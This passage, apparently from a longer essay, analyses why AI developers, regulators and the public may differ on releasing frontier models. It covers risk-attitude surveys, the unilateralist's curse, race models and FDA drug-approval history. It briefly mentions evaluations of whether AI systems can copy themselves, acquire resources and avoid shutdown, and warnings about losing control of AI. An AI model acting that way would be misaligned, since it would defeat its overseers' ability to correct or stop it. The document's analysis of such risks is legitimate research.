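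Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018). Framing strongly affected their choices about risk, and across all the tasks the politicians were at least as prone to such biases as ordinary citizens. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (2017), Jona Linde and Barbara Vis found somewhat smaller biases among Dutch members of parliament than among other people. The World Bank also found a framing effect among its own staff when it gave them a version of the disease problem for its *World Development Report 2015*. About three-quarters chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and about a third did when they were described as deaths.

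A shift of that size is much larger than the differences between occupations. An official who thinks of holding back a model as keeping people safe could reject the model, then approve it after a briefing that described the delay as patients dying, even though neither the estimate nor the official's underlying values had changed.

There is better evidence that civil servants are cautious than that entrepreneurs are bold. In *Public Sector Employees: Risk Averse and Altruistic?* (2012), Margaretha Buurman and colleagues used a large Dutch survey that let respondents choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity as a real reward. Public employees were significantly less likely than private employees to choose the lottery ticket, though the stakes were small.

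There are good reasons not to apply any of these results directly to AI. Most of the gambles had known odds and affected only the player, whereas releasing a frontier model has unknown odds, and most of the people it could harm are strangers. Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz also showed in 2002 that people who take financial risks don't reliably take risks with their health or safety, so a founder who takes large financial risks might still be very careful about safety.

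A person's job can affect their decisions about risk more than their temperament does. A civil servant who likes taking risks may still refuse to approve a model because the rules require it or because a disaster would end their career. Tests of general risk attitude don't measure these pressures.

Written rules are some guide to what officials would accept. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action to reduce it. This sets only a very loose upper limit on what officials would tolerate, since hardly anybody would publicly defend accepting such a risk.

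### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have asked developers, officials and the public whether they would accept the same AI gamble. Claims that one group tolerates more AI risk than another therefore rest on answers to different questions.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) directly compares two of the groups, though on an unusual subject. It surveyed AI researchers and members of the public with the same questions about building AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the public leaned towards agreeing that governments should discourage such systems (average 0.30), while the researchers leaned towards disagreeing (−0.53). This is a substantial gap of about 0.65 standard deviations.

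But on average, neither group wanted governments to encourage the technology (−0.47 for the public and −0.22 for the researchers). The researchers' answers suggest a dislike of government steering in either direction more than enthusiasm for taking the risk. The question also didn't specify a probability of harm or a fixed benefit. The public tended to think such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI (0.76), so a higher risk estimate could explain some of their opposition.

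A proper test would describe the same model to developers, regulators and the public, such as one that would save 100,000 lives a year but might cause an attack that killed a million people. Researchers would give each person a randomly chosen probability of the attack, from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million, and ask whether they would approve the release. They would also need to ask whether people believed the stated odds, because a respondent who thought the real odds were twice as high would be judging a different risk.

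Such a study could compare the public with laboratory staff and agency officials, who number in the thousands. It would be much less informative about the people who now make the final decision, because there are so few of them. A survey of 30 senior executives would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and only a handful of chief executives run frontier developers.

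## Whether risk attitudes explain the disagreement

If developers want to release systems that regulators or the public would hold back, the reason may be that developers are more willing to take risks. Nobody has tested this by offering all three groups the same gamble, and at least four other explanations would account for the same disagreement.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and an official wants to hold it back. The developer may think a disaster is less likely, or expect the model to do more good. The official may distrust the company's safety tests. The developer may own shares that would rise after a release, while the official would take the blame for a disaster. Or the two may have the same beliefs and incentives, and the developer may be more willing to gamble. The right remedy depends on which of these explains the disagreement.

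| Explanation | What differs | What might narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | Beliefs about how likely and how bad the harm is | Evidence that both people accept |
| Expected benefits | Beliefs about how much good the model will do | Results from a limited release |
| Risk attitudes | Willingness to gamble at fixed odds | Safeguards that satisfy the more cautious person |
| Trust in institutions | Confidence in whoever tests or oversees the model | Independent testing |
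| Stakes | Who gains and who gets hurt | Liability or compensation |

### Separating estimates from limits

A person approves a release if their estimate of the risk, p, is below their limit, p*. Dividing p by p* therefore shows how far they are from changing their mind. A result of 10 means that the risk is ten times what they would accept, and a result of 0.1 means that it is a tenth of it. The gap between two people, A and B, is the ratio of these results:

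(p_A ÷ p*_A) ÷ (p_B ÷ p*_B) = (p_A ÷ p_B) × (p*_B ÷ p*_A)

Suppose the official puts the chance of disaster at 2% and would accept up to 0.1%, while the developer puts it at 0.02% and would accept up to 0.5%. The official's estimate is 20 times their own limit, and the developer's is 0.04 times their own limit, so the two ratios differ by a factor of 500. That is the product of a 100-fold difference in their estimates and a 5-fold difference in their limits. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the difference in estimates accounts for about 74% of the gap.

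If the official adopted the developer's risk estimate of 0.02%, the official would approve the deployment, because that estimate is below the official's limit of 0.1%. Adopting the developer's limit of 0.5% instead would not change the decision, because the official's own estimate is 2%. The difference in estimates is therefore the one that matters to this decision, but the ratios alone don't show that. If the two estimates were 0.3% and 0.003%, the combined gap in estimates and limits would still be 500-fold, but adopting either the developer's estimate or the developer's limit would change the official's decision.

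The developer's limit may be five times as high because the developer expects about five times as much benefit or bears about a fifth of the harm, so the difference doesn't show that the developer is less risk-averse.

Distrust can also look like a different reading of the evidence. Suppose a company reports a 0.1% risk, but an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests missed something and the true risk is 20%. The official's estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the company's.

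There is also a rough limit to how much of the disagreement risk attitudes could explain. In the example based on Jones's model, the least risk-averse person would accept 3.5 times as much risk as the most risk-averse. Adding the strongest of Buchak's weightings considered earlier raises this to 35 times. Differences of that size could easily decide a close case, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundredfold.

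### Why experts' estimates stay apart

Some gaps between experts' estimates are that large. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, worked together to identify the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely, and put the chance that AI would outperform people in most economically important work by 2100 at about 90%.

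The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to part of that question, so asking the same people again would be useful.

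The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, though this question also counted outcomes short of extinction, such as a major fall in population. Much of the dispute about this century therefore seems to be about how fast the world will change. Someone who expects slow change, with time to correct mistakes, can be as cautious as anyone else and still give a low probability of catastrophe this century.

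The collaboration is good evidence that discussion doesn't reliably bring estimates together, but it exaggerates how much experts usually disagree, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. In the institute's larger tournament, the median expert's estimate of extinction risk was only about eight times the median superforecaster's, and differences in attitude could produce a gap of that size. The organisers asked for probabilities, not limits, so the participants may have had very different limits too.

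Adversarial collaborations also commonly end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers who had taken part in them were asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Some gaps in reported risk may arise because people answer different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one visible side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of a star is 1 in 6 if you count only the side known to have one, and 4 in 6 if you also count the three unseen sides. Two people with the same information could therefore report risks that differ fourfold, depending on how they treat what they don't know.

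### Whether familiarity explains the estimates

Sceptics might give low estimates because they haven't come across the arguments for worrying. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to rate how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name.

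Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity was more clearly linked to beliefs about control. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off badly behaved AI systems, compared with 41% of the other experts.

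Safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They made up only about 9% of the sample, but they knew these ideas well and were far more worried than the other experts. People who are already worried are more likely to go into safety research, so these researchers may have been worried before they learned the ideas.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

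The Harvard event did change some people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk afterwards, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, estimates were not significantly related to familiarity with the subject, which counts against the idea that knowing the arguments makes people worry. The speaker was one of the study's two authors, and attendees may have felt some pressure to report more concern just after a talk about extinction.

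Field's results suggest that views on pace correlate with beliefs about control. Experts rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that we can always turn off badly behaved AI. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. We would expect this gap if the two groups differed in p. But Field did not measure their willingness to take risks, and people who want AGI for other reasons may believe AI can always be turned off because they find the belief comforting.

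### What predicts support for regulation

Researchers can use public surveys to compare perceived risk with trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from about 1,100 American adults surveyed between May and July 2023. Respondents said whether they thought AI was likely to cause extinction or to harm them, other Americans or future generations. They also said how much they trusted governments, AI companies and AI itself, and whether they supported slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems.

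The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.49 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk also scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support, when the other factors were equal.

| Predictor | Slowdown, risk left out | Slowdown, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
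| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Including it also roughly halved the coefficients for trust in AI and trust in companies in the model of views on slowdowns. This fits the idea that trust affects these views partly by lowering the harm people expect from a company's products. But the same results would appear if people first decided that AI was safe and then came to trust the companies that make it.

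These coefficients depend heavily on what the analysis controls for, as the result for government shows. On a single question about trust in governments, people with more trust were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), largely because they also tended to trust companies and AI. The coefficient for that question becomes positive, at about 0.08, only when the analysis compares people with similar trust in companies and AI. The larger coefficients in the table come from an index that also covers whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it measures more than trust.

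Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. High trust in technology firms added 0.13 points and high trust in government added 0.12, but neither effect was statistically significant. Trust in companies may have mattered less here than in the American survey because Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI "requires regulation". Someone who trusts AI companies can still agree with that, but would be less likely to support a ban.

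The survey question about risk ran from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so a high score could mean that a person expected a lot of harm or very little benefit. The coefficient of 0.63 can't separate those explanations. People at the midpoint of the scale supported regulation 0.21 points less than those who saw AI as an opportunity. If support rose with perceived risk, their support would have been between that of people who saw AI as an opportunity and people who saw it as a risk. One possible reason is careless answering, since about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check.

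The survey also offers some evidence about stakes. Support for regulation did not differ significantly between workers in different kinds of occupation, although some jobs are presumably more exposed to AI than others. But when Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of proposed rules, emphasizing safety over innovation made a rule about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The effect was 8.5 points smaller among highly educated, high-income professionals and managers than among people with none of those advantages. These professionals and managers may expect to gain more from innovation, or they may see less danger.

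Neither survey measured risk attitudes. The factors they did measure left 54% of the variation unexplained in the American survey and 85% in the international one. Differences in risk attitude could account for some of that, but so could mood, misread questions and anything else the researchers didn't measure. Bullock and colleagues also say their data can't establish causes. For example, a person who already wants to restrain technology companies may rate AI as dangerous for that reason.

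Both surveys explain differences within the public, but the same factors may not explain why the public differs from developers. Perceived risk can explain that difference only if developers perceive less risk than the public does. Brauner and colleagues report that academic AI experts do, but there is little evidence about the staff of frontier developers.

### How values can shape estimates

The p and p* rule treats an estimate as a belief about facts and a limit as a matter of values. Dan Kahan, who replied to Sunstein, argues that values influence the estimates too. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) defines the *cultural cognition of risk* as people's tendency to form perceptions of risk that suit their values. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* traces the idea to Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky,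 who held that people's beliefs about danger support the kind of society they prefer. For example, someone who values free enterprise may doubt that an industry is dangerous, since the danger would justify restricting it.

In their main experiment, Kahan and colleagues described a fictional scientist with impressive qualifications who had written about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. Some participants read that he thought the risk was high, and others that he thought it was low. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when he reached the conclusion that people with their values usually hold. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* sums up the claim as "culture is prior to fact", meaning that people's values affect which evidence they recognise as good.

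If the same is true of AI, a developer and a critic of the industry could read the same test results for Astra and reach very different estimates, because each doubts the other's experts. More testing would then do little to bring their estimates closer unless both trusted the tester. The hundredfold gap between estimates in the earlier example might itself come from a difference in values.

Critics dispute both the explanation and the evidence. If people accept only experts they already agree with, telling them about a scientific consensus should push them further apart. But Stephan Lewandowsky, Gilles Gignac and Samuel Vaughan found in 2013 that telling people about the consensus on climate change reduced the effect of their political worldview on their beliefs. Sander van der Linden and colleagues have argued that there is no need to choose between culture and cognition. Kahan and Carpenter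 defended their position in *Reply to 'Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma'*. Both sides want more studies outside the laboratory.

The result with the fictional scientist may also have a simpler explanation. Whatever their values, people who are 95% sure that a claim is false have some reason to doubt the competence of someone who asserts it. People who get their information from different sources would then judge the scientist differently, even if they had no wish to protect their way of life.

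For AI, the evidence that values drive estimates of risk is weak so far. Political orientation did not predict support for a slowdown in the American survey, and its small link with support for bans disappeared once the analysis included perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant effect of left-right ideology on support for regulation. However, left-right scales differ from Kahan's measures of worldview. Views may also be dividing along party lines as AI becomes a political issue. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly.

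### An experiment to separate the explanations

The test proposed earlier, in which all three groups judge the same release at randomly chosen odds, would need a few additions to separate the five explanations. Researchers would first ask each person to estimate the harm and benefit from a real model, such as Astra, so that the invented odds in later questions could not influence these estimates.

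Each person would then approve or refuse a series of invented releases. The researchers would vary the odds, the number of people a disaster would kill, the number of lives the model would save, who would bear the harm and who had produced the figures.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Risk estimates | Groups give different odds for the real model but approve the same invented releases |
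| Expected benefits | Groups expect different benefits from the real model but approve the same invented releases |
| Risk attitudes | One group approves more releases when the odds, benefits, victims and source are identical |
| Trust in institutions | The gap between groups changes when an independent body vouches for the figures instead of a company |
| Stakes | The gap changes when the description changes who gains and who bears the harm |

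A person's p* for the stated benefit is the probability at which they switch from approval to refusal. With each person's estimate of p for the real model and their p* for a release with similar benefits, researchers could calculate how much of the gap between any two people came from their estimates and how much from their limits. They could also combine one group's estimates with another's limits, as in the swap between the developer and the official, and count how many decisions changed.

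Some of the releases should have nothing to do with AI. If developers approved more AI models than officials did, but were no more willing to approve a new pesticide with the same odds, the cause would probably be specific to AI rather than a greater general willingness to take risks. Developers might doubt the stated risk, for example, or value technical progress for its own sake. Other descriptions could give a range, such as 0.1% to 5%, instead of a single figure, to show whether one group is more averse to ambiguity.

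The study would not have to be very large. About 390 people in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% approval in one group and 60% in another. Getting honest answers from people with an interest in the result would be harder. Developers who expected the findings to influence regulation might understate the risk or claim to be more cautious than they are, and officials might do the same to look responsible.

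## How the decision rule favours bold or cautious deciders

Even if researchers could measure everyone's p and p* exactly, they would still need to know the decision rule to predict which AI models would reach the public. The five members of the earlier citizens' assembly wrote down limits from 0% to 5%. If every member had a veto, the limit would be 0%. If any one member could approve a release, the limit would in effect be 5%, even though the members' attitudes to risk were the same.

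### The unilateralist's curse

The rule matters even when people want the same outcome and differ only in their estimates. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good and could each launch a project alone. Each goes ahead if they estimate the project's value to be above zero. Each estimate contains a random error and is as likely to be too high as too low. One favourable estimate is enough to launch the project, so the decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

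Suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1, and developers' estimates of it have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that five developers all refuse is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 58%. With ten developers, that chance is 82%.

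Making every developer more cautious would only partly help. If all five refused to release any model they valued at less than 0.5, at least one would still release this model 29% of the time. A single developer willing to release any model it valued above zero would release it only 16% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Everyone else's restraint did not prevent this, because one person could introduce the rabbits without the others' agreement.

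The 58% and 82% figures apply only if developers' errors are independent. In practice, the errors would be correlated, because AI companies run similar tests, hire from one another and read the same research. The table gives the chance that at least one developer releases the harmful model.

| Developers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 16% | 16% |
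| Five | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Ten | 82% | 54% | 16% |

If ten developers all make the same errors, they are no more dangerous than one. But comparing notes won't improve their judgment, because it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

### When one body can block a release

Suppose that a release is worth +1 and that any one of five bodies can veto it. Each body vetoes it if its own estimate is more than 1 too low, which again happens 16% of the time, so at least one body blocks the release 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, as one example, but accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistaken estimates.

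The next table compares several rules, assuming that every decider is equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of allowing a release worth −1 | Chance of blocking a release worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five developers can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of five decides | 3% | 3% |
| Any of five bodies can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
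| Any of five developers can propose, one agency must approve | 9% | 16% |

The last row is a simple form of approval regulation. A single agency stops most of the harmful releases that an over-optimistic developer would make, and blocks far fewer good ones than five separate vetoes would. This advantage shrinks if the agency relies on the developer's tests, because the two will then tend to make the same mistakes. It also shrinks if the agency judges each of five similar models separately, because the developers then get five chances at a lenient verdict.

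### Correcting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the group's bias towards acting.

One way to follow the principle is to share evidence before anyone decides. This takes time, and some of the evidence may be too dangerous to circulate. People may still disagree afterwards, as the worried and sceptical forecasters did after eight weeks of debate.

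A developer could instead correct its own estimate. Its decision makes a difference only if every other developer has refused, and those refusals are evidence that its estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the safety margin this justifies if the true values of projects are also normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two developers, each should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Four developers using that threshold would release a model worth −1 9% of the time, instead of 50%, and would still release one worth +1 94% of the time.

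The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects that the curse applies only to naive agents, since rational ones would make such a correction without being told. Its example suggests that rationality isn't enough. Fifteen scientists are deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a 75% chance of judging correctly whether it would do good. If they all followed their own judgement, at least one would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. Rational scientists who couldn't talk to each other would publish only about 15% of the time when the paper looked good to them, but a harmful paper would still be published in about 43% of cases. With a majority vote, that would fall to 2%.

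The post also cites evidence that firms bidding in American federal auctions allow for the winner's curse. But a firm that bids too much loses its own money, whereas other people suffer much of the harm when a developer is too optimistic about a model.

The remaining option is for developers to keep their own opinions but defer to a law, an institution or a vote. In the table above, a majority vote of five does much better than any other rule, but if the voters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would allow the harmful release 11% of the time instead of 3%. A vote also fails if one developer intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws can leave the same problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a model is the most likely to allow it.

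*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse has done more good than harm, drawing on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset an excessive respect for authority.

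Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions often already deal with the problem. A chemist can send a doubtful molecule on to the next stage of drug development because later trials are designed to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. AI has more rules now than when he wrote, but the main European and state laws still don't require official approval.

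### Who becomes a developer

Another weakness of a vote among developers is that it includes mostly people who liked the idea of building the technology. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people could have acquired the means to build it but didn't, because they thought it was a bad idea.

If frontier companies select for people who accept more risk, the typical developer will be bolder than the typical citizen, and averaging the developers' views will not remove the difference. This problem is separate from the curse, which would arise even if the developers were a random sample of humanity.

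Selection for boldness could happen at several points. Starting a frontier company means risking a career. Investors with shares in many companies can afford for most of them to fail if one succeeds enormously, so they have a reason to back founders who take large gambles. Employees who become uneasy can leave. Suppose half of all AI researchers are bold and half are cautious, and the bold ones are four times as likely to join a frontier developer. Its staff will then be 80% bold. If 15% of the cautious staff and 5% of the bold staff leave each year, and the company doesn't replace them, its staff will be 87% bold after five years.

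Those numbers are invented, and there is little evidence about the real ones. No published study seems to have compared the risk attitudes of people who joined frontier developers with those of people who refused to join or later left. Experiments on other entrepreneurs found them little more willing to gamble than anyone else. The safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic may have been more cautious than their colleagues, or they may just as well have raised their estimates of p.

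The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic included people who worried a great deal about advanced AI and thought it would be safer if they built it themselves. They may have been no bolder than researchers who stayed away. Someone who thinks AI will arrive whatever they do has less reason to abstain than an equally cautious person who thinks abstaining would help. Frontier companies may therefore select for the belief that AI will arrive anyway more than for a liking for risk.

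### How racing lowers caution

Competition can also favour bold companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the developers most willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence. But a race can make developers less careful even if they all start with the same attitude to risk.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

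Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se on average, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

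The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

All the teams in each row have the same preferences, so no difference in risk attitude is involved. An observer who saw five teams neglecting safety might conclude that they were reckless, but the same teams would take full precautions if there were only two of them and neither knew its own capability.

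In *Racing to Ruin*, a later model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that whether rivals would slow down depends on how the risk compares with the profit from continuing. For example, suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3%, lower its rival's by 2%, and carry a 2% chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If both continue, each gains about 1% for a 2% chance of losing everything, so both would be better off stopping. But if one stops, the other can gain 3% by continuing, so neither stops.

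If the chance of disaster is 4% instead, a firm will want to stop if its rival also stops. If the rival continues, stopping would reduce the firm's profits without removing the danger. Some company heads describe their position this way. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a joint pause.

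These models give different answers on whether firms should know how far their rivals have got. In the 2013 model, this knowledge raises the danger, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, whereas firms in the 2026 model can see what a rival does and respond. Real developers can respond too, which favours openness, at least where they trust each other to slow down.

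Gan (2026) estimates the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would also slow down, but not as much.

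Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition to match that speed, so the model does not independently predict that companies will race. The large fall in risk also depends on assuming that each year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage.

More competitors can make the problem worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if there are enough firms, each will race towards artificial general intelligence even though it expects to be worse off if it succeeds. But competition can also delay a release. According to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience at the rival's expense.

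*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced each other, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not significantly predict unsafe choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than 80% higher when the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round.

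The experiment supports the idea that a rival's behaviour can matter more than temperament, but the result about rivals came from an exploratory analysis run after the planned tests had failed. The effect of falling behind was weaker than the title suggests and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer's risks fall largely on other people.

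Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they don't generally compete by abandoning safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that this is because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of the harm they cause. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) proposes a limit on the pace of development that adjusts as evidence about the danger arrives. The limit would work whatever a company's preferences, so a regulator might not need to know the company's attitude to risk.

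### Blame and the drug regulator

Officials have incentives to be too cautious. If a model they approved causes a disaster, investigators can identify the victims and trace the decision, but nobody can name the patients a rejected model would have saved.

This difference in blame can have a large effect. In the earlier example, the limit p* was 1% for someone who counted every harm and benefit in full, and 9.2% for a developer who bore only a tenth of the harm. For a risk-neutral official who feels all of the harm but only a tenth of the lost benefit, the limit would be about 0.1%. The developer's limit is about 90 times the official's, although neither is more risk-averse than the other.

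Economists have looked for such excessive caution in drug approval. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But the decline began before 1962 and also happened in other countries, so the law can't have caused all of it.

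Better evidence comes from the 1990s, when new fees from drug companies let the FDA hire more reviewers and work faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years.

But delay has also saved people, and haste can be dangerous. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

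The *drug lag*, the delay between a medicine's approval abroad and its approval in the United States, can also look worse than it was. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates how strict drug trials should be by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, using data on how much damage each disease does. Under the usual standard, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, the paper puts the best threshold at 27.9%, so the usual standard is far too strict.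 For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual standard is too lenient. Fear of blame would make a regulator too strict about both diseases, so these errors look more like the result of applying one standard to very different diseases.

Regulators can also face more pressure to approve a product than to refuse it, particularly when the people waiting for it are organised. The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021 after patient groups campaigned for it, although none of the 11 outside advisers who voted had accepted the case that it worked.

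In AI, that pressure would come mostly from the very rich companies that want to release a model. Officials may also fear blame for letting another country get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials in a race between countries could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

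## How earlier dangerous technologies were approved

During the Second World War, physicists who thought they were racing Germany had to judge a risk to the whole planet. Biologists, nuclear regulators, aircraft engineers and patients have since had to judge smaller risks.

### Three chances in a million

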